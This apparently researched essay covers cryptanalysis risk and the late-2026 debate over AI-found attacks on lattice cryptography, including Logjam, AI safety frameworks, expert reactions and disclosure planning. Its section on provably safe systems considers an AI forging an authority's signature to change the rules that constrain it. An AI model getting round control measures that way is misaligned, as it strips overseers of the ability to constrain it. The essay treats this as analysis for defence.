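NIST also suggested limits on how many steps a quantum computer could run one after another. The lowest was 2^40, roughly the number it expected a quantum computer to run in a year. The highest was 2^96, the number for a thousand years on a computer with atom-sized qubits and signals travelling at the speed of light.

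NIST could describe the attacker's hardware in this much detail, but not the attacker's mathematics. Designers put a scheme in a category by estimating how much computation the best attack they know would take, and that estimate can fall. A 2010 paper proposed lattices with 256 dimensions and estimated that breaking them would take about 2^150 operations. According to the cr.yp.to blog, a series of later papers each cut a few bits from that estimate. FrodoKEM, which builds on the 2010 design, now uses at least 640 dimensions.

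A single figure for the attacker's budget can also leave out the number of targets. Suppose 2^40 people each encrypt the same known message with their own AES-128 key, and the attacker needs any one of the keys. He can compare each guess with all 2^40 ciphertexts at once, so he needs only about 2^88 guesses instead of 2^128. According to the cr.yp.to blog, the original FrodoKEM had a similar weakness: if people sent 2^40 ciphertexts to one public key of the smallest version, an attacker could decrypt one of them with a large but currently feasible calculation. FrodoKEM's designers then revised the scheme.

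### A margin for unknown attacks

AES-128 has ten rounds, and the best published attacks reach seven. The other three rounds are a margin against undiscovered or secret attacks.

RAND, a US research organisation, used a similar approach in 2024 to recommend ways of protecting AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It defined five security levels. A level 4 system should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. RAND assumed that these attackers know many unpublished software flaws and have other capabilities that may be years ahead of public knowledge, so it asked for four independent layers of security. It asked for eight at level 5, which should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

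It's hard to say how big a margin should be. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought its level 3 measures were enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top states. Layers also add little if they share a weakness. If four layers all check the same type of signature, an attacker who can forge that type gets through all of them.

A security margin protects well against gradual progress in cryptanalysis but poorly against a sudden break of the whole scheme. SIKE came in several sizes, and its designers intended the largest to be about as hard to break as AES-256. Castryck and Decru's attack broke even the largest in less than a day.

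### What IBM and the NSA knew about DES

The US cipher DES, which IBM designed in the early 1970s with advice from the NSA, is the best-documented case of a secret lead in cryptanalysis. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, the method that Gohr's neural network later learned to exploit. It tracks how small changes in a message affect the cipher's output. The method easily broke several ciphers of the time, but against full DES it needed about 2^47 chosen messages, which made it hardly more practical than trying all 2^56 keys.

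Biham and Shamir noticed that even small changes to DES's substitution tables usually made it much weaker, which suggested that the designers had known about differential cryptanalysis. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed that IBM had known of the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design criteria secret because they would have revealed a powerful attack that worked against many other ciphers.

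Public researchers were therefore about 16 years behind, though not on every attack. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different one, linear cryptanalysis, which broke DES with about 2^43 known messages. DES's tables don't resist it especially well, so the designers either didn't know about it or didn't think it was important.

A similar lead may be harder to keep today, since far more cryptographers work in public than in 1974. But Anthropic credited its November lattice results to models that nobody outside the company could use, so private organisations may again have tools that public researchers lack.

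### How Logjam separated evidence from inference

In 2015 Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues made the best-known modern claim of this kind in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, arguing that a state could have broken much of the internet's Diffie–Hellman key agreement. They based this on a demonstration, a cost estimate and a reading of leaked documents. Nobody from the NSA has confirmed the claim.

The older form of Diffie–Hellman does its arithmetic modulo a large prime, and in 2015 millions of servers used the same few primes. Most of the computation in the number field sieve for discrete logarithms depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do one huge calculation in advance, then use the results to solve each key exchange that uses that prime fairly quickly.

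Adrian and colleagues did this for two 512-bit primes. Those primes were a leftover from the 1990s, when US export rules limited the strength of encryption, and modern browsers no longer asked for them. But a flaw in TLS let an attacker on the network get round this:

1. *Change the request.* The attacker alters the browser's first message so that it asks the server for weak, export-grade key agreement.
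2. *Change the label on the reply.* The server signs its 512-bit prime and its half of the exchange, but the signature doesn't cover the type of key agreement. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary Diffie–Hellman, and the browser accepts it.
3. *Find the server's secret.* This takes about a minute with the stored results. The attacker can then compute the shared key and complete the handshake while posing as the server.

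This attack, called Logjam, worked against about 8% of the sites that used encryption among the million most popular. Browser makers responded by refusing short primes.

The evidence for longer primes was weaker:

| Prime | Work in advance | Work for each exchange | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | about 10 core-years | about 10 minutes of one core's time | Measured |
| 768 bits | 36,500 core-years | 2 core-days | Estimated from smaller records |
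| 1,024 bits | 45 million core-years | 30 core-days | Mostly extrapolated with the sieve's formula |

By their estimate, custom chips for the 1,024-bit relation search would cost about $8 million. The linear algebra would take the fastest US supercomputer of the time 117 years, so finishing it in one year would require about $11 billion worth of such machines. Custom hardware might reduce that to hundreds of millions of dollars. The US budget for signals intelligence and codebreaking was $10.5 billion in 2012, so the attack looked affordable. It also looked worthwhile, because breaking one common prime would have exposed about 66% of the virtual private networks (VPNs) they scanned.

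Later records suggest that the estimates were too high. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues computed a discrete logarithm for a 795-bit prime in roughly 3,000 core-years, less than a tenth of the estimate for a 768-bit prime. If the 1,024-bit estimate was too high by a similar factor, the true figure was around 4 million core-years.

Adrian and colleagues looked for evidence that a state had carried out such an attack, not just that it could pay for one, in leaked documents about an NSA system that decrypted VPN traffic. The system sent recorded key exchanges to powerful computers, which returned the session keys. It needed both halves of each exchange and any password the two sides had shared in advance, which is what an attacker who could solve Diffie–Hellman would need. The documents also described malicious software planted on VPN equipment, but decrypting traffic from those devices didn't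 require the recorded exchanges.

The documents give the NSA's goal as 100,000 keys an hour, which fits this explanation less well. At 30 core-days each, that would require 72 million processor cores running constantly. Custom chips could greatly reduce this number, and solving one exchange can reveal the keys for several sessions, so the goal doesn't rule out the explanation. Adrian and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation was "not dispositive". The 512-bit break is a fact, a state's ability to attack 1,024 bits is a well-supported estimate, and the NSA's use of the attack is a plausible guess.

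### Cryptanalysis in AI safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that state which capabilities would make a model dangerous and how the companies would respond. These frameworks also have to describe an attacker before all the evidence is available. Their cyber sections mostly cover software flaws and intrusions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Neither definition mentions cryptanalysis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers more broadly to large-scale, sophisticated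 cyberattacks, including on critical systems.

Other companies used similar terms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in early 2025, gave unknown software flaws, complex malware and hard-to-detect intrusions as its examples of dangerous cyber operations. The test in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was whether a model would make high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, written for governments by an international group of experts, discussed AI's cyber risks mainly in terms of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

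These definitions would probably cover a practical attack on RSA, but the fit is imperfect. If a model wrote down a fast factoring algorithm and a person used it to read recorded messages, the model would not have carried out an attack itself, and nobody would have broken into a system. The model's ability might count as High in OpenAI's framework because it removes a bottleneck, but it doesn't clearly meet either definition of Critical. Tests of how well a model exploits software might also miss it.

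OpenAI's criteria give good reasons to track cryptanalysis separately. The criteria are whether a capability could plausibly cause severe harm, whether the capability can be measured, whether the harm would be new, and whether it would be immediate or impossible to undo. CryptanalysisBench shows that some measurement is possible, and nobody can make a message secret again after an attacker has read it. Plausibility is the hardest criterion to meet because it depends on whether a fast attack exists.

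RAND comes closer to naming the problem. Its 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including encryption vulnerabilities and deliberate backdoors in algorithms, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) does the same for the techniques behind AI systems and counts 44 ways to steal them. Encryption matters less for techniques, because someone can give one away in a brief conversation.

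Companies can act on a threshold before they have proof that a model has reached it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. A framework could treat cryptanalysis the same way. But Anthropic wrote in July that researchers still needed to consider how to react if a model found an attack with immediate real-world effects, and that this would require input from universities, governments and industry.

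### Would cryptography hold against a superintelligence?

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on cryptography. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) suggests that dangerous equipment, such as DNA synthesisers, military drones and AI chips, should act only after secure hardware has checked that the action obeys formal rules. The hardware would check digital signatures, formal proofs about programs, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The paper argues that an AI system "can't do what is provably impossible", however intelligent it is.

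The argument works for formal proofs. If the logic is consistent, a false theorem has no proof, so even a superintelligent system can't find one.

Signatures, by contrast, can be forged in principle. An Ed25519 signature is 512 bits long, and for any program, some 512-bit string would pass the check. The only protection is that every known way of finding such a string takes too long. Many efficient zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation, because convincing "proofs" of false statements exist but are hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way, so signatures aren't safe enough by this standard.

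How much this matters depends on what the signatures do. A chip that checks a program's formal proof on the spot doesn't need a signature for that check, but it does need a way to verify that a change to the rules came from a legitimate authority. An AI system that could forge that authority's signature could change the rules rather than have to break them. Hash-based signatures would make forgery less likely because they need less mathematical structure, but they still rely on an unproved assumption.

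Tegmark and Omohundro list protecting cryptosystems from AI among the problems still to solve, and they don't claim that today's ciphers are unbreakable. They expect every human-level AI to break codes as well as the best human hackers, but their proposal needs cryptography that holds against attackers who are better than any human.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) raises a broader objection, quoting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a real system safe even given reasonable assumptions about physics and the system's surroundings. Side channels illustrate the problem, because a proof about a chip's logic doesn't cover its power use unless somebody thought to include it.

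Knodel quotes Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG, as saying that cryptography's future "cannot depend solely on the hope that our existing assumptions survive AI." He wants researchers to put considerable resources into attacking today's assumptions and finding stronger foundations. Designers can also rely less on cryptography. At RAND's highest security level, model weights that aren't used in production stay on a completely isolated network, so an attacker has no traffic to decrypt.

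### Imagined breaks and unpublished ones

The rumours of November 2026 show how people can treat an imagined break as a capability that someone already has. On 29 November Steve Weis of Anthropic posted a link to CIRG's new website. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), this set off speculation about a breakthrough, although Weis said that the group was independent and that his post wasn't an announcement. Knodel observes that people took coordination itself as a sign of catastrophe. The group's existence was weak evidence that anyone could break RSA, because cryptographers had good reason to form it either way. Unlike the Logjam researchers, the people spreading the rumour had no demonstration, cost estimate or leaked document.

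Acting on an unverified claim can make a system less safe. On 31 July Daniel Simon posted the claimed quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would have undermined ML-KEM. Keyfactor, a security vendor, reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry refuted it on 15 August with a machine-checked proof. A company that went back to X25519 alone on 31 July would have sent two weeks of traffic that a future quantum computer could read, without gaining any security.

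The opposite mistake is to assume that attackers can't break a system because no one has published a break. A public break of RSA would probably have caused unmistakable disruption by now, as Thoughtworks argues, but an agency that secretly broke RSA to read messages would cause no such disruption. The cr.yp.to blog calls it a "glaring risk-management error" to consider only known attacks, because planners then react to failures instead of preparing for them.

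In the recent case of HAWK, anyone who relied on published research would have overestimated the scheme's security during the weeks between Anthropic's private warning to its designers and the public announcement, even though the people who found the attack intended to publish it. With DES, IBM and the NSA did not intend to publish what they knew, and the public stayed unaware of it for 16 years.

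A clean published record is still useful evidence, because it means that many capable people have looked for an attack and nobody willing to publish has found one. For RSA, that makes a secret practical break unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

### Mosca's inequality

Planners don't need to know whether a break will happen in order to work out how long they would be exposed if it did. Michele Mosca, a Canadian researcher in quantum computing, proposed a simple test. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the cryptography, and z the number of years until someone can break it. There is a problem if

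x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 15 years, needs 5 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects its current encryption to be broken in 12 years. Messages it sends just before it finishes migrating, in year 5, must stay secret until year 20. An attacker who recorded them could read them from year 12, so they are exposed for 8 years.

Messages sent today must stay secret until year 15, so they are exposed for 3 years however quickly the hospital migrates. If the migration took 1 year instead of 5, the worst exposure would fall from 8 years to 4. The data's lifetime and the migration time therefore matter as much as the date of the break, and the hospital knows much more about those two than about the date.

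The inequality assumes that attackers record encrypted data now, along with the public parts of the key exchange, and decrypt it later. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministries and central banks, warned banks about this practice in 2024 (SC Media's *G7 Cyber Expert Group warns financial sector of quantum computing*). Passive eavesdropping leaves no trace in the conversation, so nobody can measure how common the practice is. Storage is cheap enough that planners should expect it for valuable targets.

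The test is usually easier to meet for signatures. A signature on a website's certificate has to be secure only while browsers trust the certificate, so migration only has to finish before the break, and 5 years is less than 12. But if a manufacturer builds a verification key permanently into a satellite or an electricity meter that will run for 20 years, that device can't migrate until someone replaces it.

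The hardest term in the inequality to estimate is z. Planners can follow progress in quantum hardware, but a mathematical discovery might come with no warning, and someone may already have made it in secret. One solution is to use a probability instead of a date. If a break has a 1% chance of happening each year, data that must stay secret for 20 years has an 18% chance of exposure. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, this falls to 2%. Both yearly figures are invented, and experts could reasonably disagree about which is closer. Even a 2% chance may be too high for the names of secret informants, but an 18% chance over 20 years may be acceptable for messages that will be worthless in a month.

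### Why hybrid schemes help, and when they don't

A hybrid key agreement lets planners avoid relying on one assumption. The browser and the server hash the secrets from X25519 and ML-KEM into one session key, so an attacker needs both secrets to compute that key.

In *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), a thread on NIST's mailing list, Mike Gardiner argued against adding elliptic curves because they give attackers more to attack and the complexity would cause exploitable bugs, all for a few years of use. The cr.yp.to blog compares the elliptic curve to a seatbelt. Developers have already had to patch Kyber's reference software three times for timing leaks, and the extra layer limits the damage from such mistakes and from new mathematical attacks.

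The case for hybrids is stronger for web traffic. Adding X25519 to ML-KEM-768 increases the size of the key exchange by less than 3%. Helme's crawl showed that hybrids are no longer rare on websites, although Gardiner had written that there were few real implementations. The added complexity may matter more for small devices or for signatures, where each extra algorithm also needs keys and certificates.

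The hybrid's benefit depends on which advance happens:

| Advance | X25519 | ML-KEM | Recorded hybrid session |
|---|---|---|---|
| A practical attack on lattices with ordinary computers | Holds | Broken | Secret until a large quantum computer exists |
| A large quantum computer | Broken | Holds | Secret |
| A large quantum computer and a practical quantum attack on lattices | Broken | Broken | Readable |
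| One classical method that works on both problems | Broken | Broken | Readable |

X25519 adds no protection against a quantum attack on lattices. Thoughtworks points out that a machine big enough to run Anthropic's algorithm would break classical cryptography easily. Combining RSA with elliptic curves would be no better, because Shor's algorithm breaks both.

Even a small chance of a shared failure can greatly increase the chance that both algorithms fail. Suppose ML-KEM and X25519 each have a 5% chance of falling to an attack on ordinary computers while the data must stay secret. If those chances are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If instead 1 percentage point of each 5% comes from a single discovery that would break both, the chance that both fail rises to about 1.2%, nearly five times as much.

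An advance on one problem can lead to advances on others that look unrelated. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm led within weeks to slightly faster, though still impractical, attacks on structured lattices. AI could also make cryptosystems that share no mathematics more likely to fail together. If a system could find a fast attack on lattices, planners should also raise their estimate of the chance that it could find one on elliptic curves.

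CIRG therefore encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and asks NIST to prioritize diverse designs (Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*). One option is to pair ML-KEM with Classic McEliece, which relies on error-correcting codes and should also resist quantum computers. But Classic McEliece's smallest public key is 261,120 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM-512. The problems underlying the two schemes are also somewhat related, since in both an attacker tries to recover a secret from linear equations with errors.

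If every part of a hybrid fails, the remaining defence is to replace it quickly, an ability called cryptographic agility. MeriTalk reports advice that organisations keep an up-to-date inventory of where they use cryptography and demand replaceable algorithms when they buy equipment. Replacement takes years partly because many applications and devices contain their own copies of the cryptographic code, each needing a separate update. In Mosca's terms, agility reduces the migration time y for every future break, including those nobody has predicted, but it does not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

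## How experts and governments judged the results of 2026

Most organisations can't check a lattice algorithm themselves, so they rely on outside judgement when deciding how urgently to replace their cryptography. In late November 2026 that judgement was hard to use, because many of the people commenting on Anthropic's result hadn't seen it. An expert's opinion is most useful when the expert has seen evidence the listener hasn't, or can assess it better, and adds little when the expert is repeating a rumour.

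### From private drafts to a public rumour

Anthropic sent drafts of its lattice papers to several cryptographers around 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also gave them to the US government. Vinod Vaikuntanathan hosted a workshop on lattices at MIT on 17 November, according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*. The programme listed a session called "Understanding the Anthropic results". NPR reports that word spread among researchers after the workshop, so some specialists knew about a lattice result before the public did.

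Scott Aaronson's public statements then became more specific over four days, as Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) recounts:

- *24 November.* He commented on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast factoring method at OpenAI, Anthropic or both. He later added that what he was nearly sure of fell far short of that.
- *25 November.* He wrote that he was "virtually certain" the companies had results that would break some of the cryptography in use. He was much less confident about what the results were.
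- *27 November.* He said he had specific information that a major advance in theoretical cryptanalysis was coming soon and would not put deployed systems in imminent danger. He had also heard rumours of more dangerous breaks, but had no details.

The advance he described on 27 November appeared three days later. Nothing published by early December supports his stronger claim of 25 November.

By that weekend, outsiders had enough information to guess what was coming. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, pointed to the workshop and suggested that Claude had found an advance on lattices that fell short of a practical attack. But most people heard something more alarming. Knodel recalls that *Nature* published a story on 26 November about a possibly devastating breakthrough, and the claim about RSA-2048 began to circulate on X on 28 November. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote that day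 that it had seen no specific, actionable information about an immediate practical threat (Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*). This accurately described the public evidence, but Coinbase couldn't know what the laboratories were holding back.

By midday on 29 November, Steve Weis's link to CIRG's new website had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). CIRG promised a statement on the site but gave no date. Hours later, an organiser of the MIT workshop changed the session's title to "Discussion", which made people more suspicious, and Elon Musk said he had heard about the RSA break from a few people. The Straits Times reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was examining the claim.

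Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, had heard of three breakthroughs, in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE (CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’*). Only the Ring-LWE claim matches what Anthropic published. Guillemet, Musk and Aaronson may all have heard versions of the same result, which changed as people passed it on, as Aaronson had warned could happen. If so, their accounts amount to only one piece of evidence.

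Anthropic published the papers on the evening of 30 November, and CIRG released its assessment the same day. Outsiders could now see that the result concerned lattices, not RSA, and that the attack was far too slow to use.

### CIRG's advice

CIRG's assessment deserves more weight than anything people said the week before, because some of its members had studied the drafts and the group gave reasons that others could challenge.

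It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. An organisation that stops migrating because ML-KEM looks weaker than before will keep using RSA or elliptic curves. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the group as saying that these "can be broken with far fewer quantum resources" than the new attack on ML-KEM would need.

CIRG also advised choosing the highest security level each application can support. Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds 864 bytes to a key exchange, which is negligible for a laptop but might matter for a sensor with a slow radio link. The larger version gives a bigger margin against gradual progress in attacks. The group's other recommendations, for hybrids, replaceable algorithms and more varied standards, protect better against a sudden break.

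The group cautioned that improvements to the attack could change its view of the standards, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*.

### What governments said on 2 December

The US Office of the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on 2 December. They confirmed that AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They had assessed the situation with the companies but didn't name any affected system (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*).

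On the same day, NSA called the AI discoveries and advances in quantum computing a "significant threat". It told operators of national security systems, which handle intelligence, military command and weapons, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The steps include inventorying existing cryptography and writing the new requirements into purchases, according to MeriTalk. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that NSA also wants operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately.

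Even a threat that is years away can be significant. The NSA particularly emphasized firmware, the built-in software that starts a device. If a military radio bought in 2026 stays in service until 2046 and can't change the algorithm that checks its firmware, the buyer is relying on that algorithm for 20 years.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said its guidance hadn't changed. The BSI told AFP that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI could undermine current encryption (The Standard). Nobody has proved that public-key schemes are secure, so that statement was already true before any AI system had attempted cryptanalysis, and it doesn't indicate how likely a break is.

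These positions are consistent. CIRG and the joint US statement described what attackers can do now, while the BSI described what nobody can rule out. NSA and the NCSC advised on what to install in the meantime. Their advice depends little on how good the new lattice attack eventually becomes, because RSA and elliptic curves are already the weaker choice against a quantum computer.

CIRG encourages hybrids, whereas NSA said in 2024 guidance that it wouldn't require them because it was confident in its chosen algorithms.

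Some observers looked for a hidden reason for NSA's urgency. Nic Carter, who invests in cryptocurrency companies, suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way to factor or compute discrete logarithms on ordinary computers, or that NSA might be worried about the lattice result (The Block). But NSA still recommends CNSA 2.0, a list of approved algorithms that includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their largest sizes, so it evidently hasn't lost confidence in lattices. It also had an ordinary reason to hurry, because its existing rules require most new equipment for national security systems to comply with that list from 1 January 2027. The joint statement's reference to "some cryptography" in use is compatible with a secret advance on RSA, but could equally refer to ML-KEM.

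### Migration dates

The US dates come from an executive order and a budget office memo, both issued in June 2026, before any of the year's AI attacks became public.

| Date | US federal agencies | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | | Complete initial planning |
| End of 2030 | Post-quantum key agreement on the most important systems | |
| 2031 | Post-quantum signatures on the same systems, by the end of the year | Migrate high-priority systems |
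| 2035 | Migrate remaining systems | Complete the transition |

The joint statement of 2 December called for faster upgrades but set no new deadlines. Some private organisations are aiming for earlier dates. The Block reports that the Ethereum Foundation wants the main layer of its network to resist both quantum computers and AI by mid-2028. Cloudflare is targeting 2029 for its own migration.

Others have barely started. Jeffrey Hoffstein of Brown University, a pioneer of lattice cryptography, told AFP that when he phones banks to urge them to switch, "all one gets back is a big yawn."

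### Forecasts about AI and encryption

Aaronson told AFP that "it would be a miracle" if all of our cryptography survived AI unscathed. He gave no date, and because he said "all", a break of one little-used scheme would prove him right.

Analysts at the newsletter SemiAnalysis made the bolder forecast that the world was "weeks or months, not years" away from having to redo all digital cryptography.

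Guillemet predicted the opposite, writing that no cryptanalysis on a classical computer would break RSA or elliptic curves at real-world key sizes, and that AES would stay secure for decades (Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026)). A single published attack would refute the first prediction, which can't be confirmed however many years pass without one.

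Justin Drake, a researcher at Ethereum, called the new quantum attack impractical but added that "history points to large constants melting." Gidney's work on factoring is an example, though the gap for ML-KEM is far larger than the one he narrowed. Vitalik Buterin, without predicting a break, asked researchers to find alternatives to structured lattices "at least as a backup", which is sensible advice even if a break is unlikely.

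In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Matthew Green writes that if there was ever a perfect time for a powerful new public ability to do cryptanalysis, "we're in it". Standards bodies are still considering many schemes like HAWK, so AI can expose weak ones before anyone depends on them. He makes exceptions if AI undermines all the hard problems, or if we live in Minicrypt, where public-key encryption is impossible. His argument is also weaker for ML-KEM, which browsers already use.

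None of these people gave a probability with their forecast, so nobody can measure how well calibrated the forecasts are. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have regularly surveyed experts since 2019 on when a quantum computer might break RSA-2048. There seems to be no comparable survey, or public forecasting question, about AI.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2021 Claus Schnorr, a respected German cryptographer, posted a factoring paper whose abstract ended with "This destroys the RSA cryptosystem" (Kolkman, 2021, *Not the Encryption Apocalypse…Yet*). If he was right, his method should have been able to factor large numbers. People circulated challenge numbers, but nobody produced the factors, and some who tried the method couldn't make it work (Wayner, 2021, *What's next for encryption if the RSA algorithm is broken?*).

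In November 2023 an anonymous document on the message board 4chan claimed that an OpenAI system called Q* had broken encryption. MPost's *Alleged Q-Star Leak Triggers Buzz About AI Encryption Breakthrough at OpenAI* (2023) repeated the leaker's figure of a 70% chance that the document was genuine. Three years later there is no public evidence for the claim.

Chinese scientists used a quantum computer to factor a 22-bit number, which a headline in October 2024 reported as cracking "military-grade encryption". Schneier (2024), in *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems*, thought the original news article wasn't bad but that people had wildly exaggerated it.

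Someone who dismissed every alarm would have been right about all three, but that is weak evidence of good judgment, because the same person would also dismiss the first true alarm. Reassuring forecasts have also been wrong. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored a 129-digit number in 1994, using a better algorithm and hundreds of computers.

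A claim's evidence has been a better guide to whether it was correct than the confidence of the people discussing it. The attacks on SIKE and HAWK-256 came with programs that recovered keys, so others could check them within hours or days.

### Who benefits from alarm or reassurance

Many of the people commenting had money at stake. Anthropic had recently gone public, and Metz reports that its share price rose by 15% amid the rumours. Investors may reward a company for seeming able to break codes, though the rise doesn't show that Anthropic encouraged the rumours.

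Companies that sell post-quantum products benefit from alarm. Alex Pruden, who runs one such company, Project Eleven, said the NSA's guidance should be a "wake-up call". In 2025 the executive chairman of another, Post-Quantum, argued in TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* that AI might threaten encryption before quantum computers do. But Coinbase and Ledger would lose business if their customers panicked.

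CIRG's members serve in a personal capacity, but they have interests. Chris Peikert is chief scientific officer at the cryptocurrency platform Algorand, and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design the schemes behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Lattice specialists have professional reasons to defend lattices, but they know more than almost anyone about attacking them. A competent group would be hard to assemble without them, so it helps that CIRG stated its assumptions and chose ones that favoured the attacker.

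The NSA protects US government systems but also tries to read foreign communications, so some cryptographers distrust its advice.

### Should Anthropic have spoken sooner?

Nadim Kobeissi had seen a draft and publicly reassured cryptocurrency owners. The day after publication, he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, said that because the result had no effect on today's security, Anthropic had "little reason to keep it secret for so long." Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, called the situation "a clown show" because all the AI laboratories had kept silent (Tom's Hardware). Knodel puts more of the blame on commentators, who she thinks should have waited for the disclosure.

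Murray's criticism is easier to make in hindsight. Outside experts needed time to check whether anyone could make the attack practical, and the two-week delay let CIRG publish its estimate on the same day as the papers. But Anthropic didn't need that estimate to know the result had nothing to do with RSA. Saying so on 28 November would have corrected the most frightening rumour without revealing how the algorithm works.

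But if a company denies every false rumour, people will take its silence about the next one as a sign that it is true. Suppose Anthropic found a practical attack on RSA and needed three months to warn software makers privately. If a rumour started during that time, Anthropic would have to lie or confirm the story by staying silent. A policy of never commenting avoids this problem but leads to more episodes like the one in November.

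### OpenAI's reported restriction

On the day Anthropic published, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Free Press Journal says OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed the report.

OpenAI has reportedly told staff not to put cryptographic questions to the models or run their own open-ended research with them. The restricted topics include lattices. Some cryptography work is still allowed, but OpenAI has reportedly limited its research on breaking encryption to people who need to know about it.

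Chen compared the danger with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October, but some organisations still had to take their sites offline as attackers rushed to exploit the flaws. A broken public-key scheme would be harder to repair, because there might be no patch to release. The discovery would also be easy to steal, since a factoring algorithm might fit on a few pages, and an employee or intruder who read them would know how the attack worked. Researchers can't undo such a discovery, so there is a case for not looking for one until the world can respond.

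The main argument against restriction is that somebody else may find the attack first. Two teams discovered the PHP flaws independently, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within ten days of each other in October, and Infobae reports that in November they published proofs of the same conjecture on the same day. If one laboratory is close to a cryptanalytic result, others probably are too. OpenAI has also released models that people outside the company can run on their own computers, and nobody can make those users follow Chen's instruction or report what they find.

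Vaikuntanathan considers having AI models search for weaknesses before adversaries do "a must". Peikert went further in an article published on 20 November, before the rumours spread widely. He asked AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones, arguing that uncertainty about what AI can do "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" (Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*).

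A restriction makes that uncertainty worse. If OpenAI had tried hard to break elliptic curves with its best models and reported failure, that would be useful evidence that the curves are secure. But outsiders can't tell whether its researchers have tried, and if they haven't, the absence of a result means very little.

It seems defensible to limit casual experiments while a small, well-secured team continues the work, and the reported instruction is closer to that than to a ban. The instruction would be easier to defend if OpenAI said publicly what the team would do with a serious finding.

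### What a real break would require

Suppose a laboratory found a way to factor any 2,048-bit key for $10,000. A workable response would include at least these steps:

1. *Prove the attack works without revealing it.* An outsider could supply a fresh RSA key for the laboratory to factor. Google took a similar approach in the spring with its quantum attack on elliptic curves. It published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a suitable circuit, but not the circuit itself, as extrasmall0, in *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, explains.
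2. *Protect software updates.* Companies that sign updates with RSA would have to send out a version that checks a different kind of signature. They would need to do this before the announcement, because attackers could forge RSA-signed updates afterwards.
3. *Replace certificates.* Websites could switch to elliptic-curve keys, which browsers already accept. Certification authorities would also have to retire their own RSA keys.
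4. *Set a publication date.* Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a bug. That may be too short here, since banks, for example, have to test changes with their payment processors. But every month of delay, and every organisation that learns the secret, makes a leak more likely.
5. *Change exposed secrets.* Passwords and access tokens sent over older RSA connections would no longer be safe if anyone had recorded the traffic.

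A break of elliptic curves would be harder to handle, because more websites now use them for signatures than use RSA, and the post-quantum replacements are larger and less widely supported.

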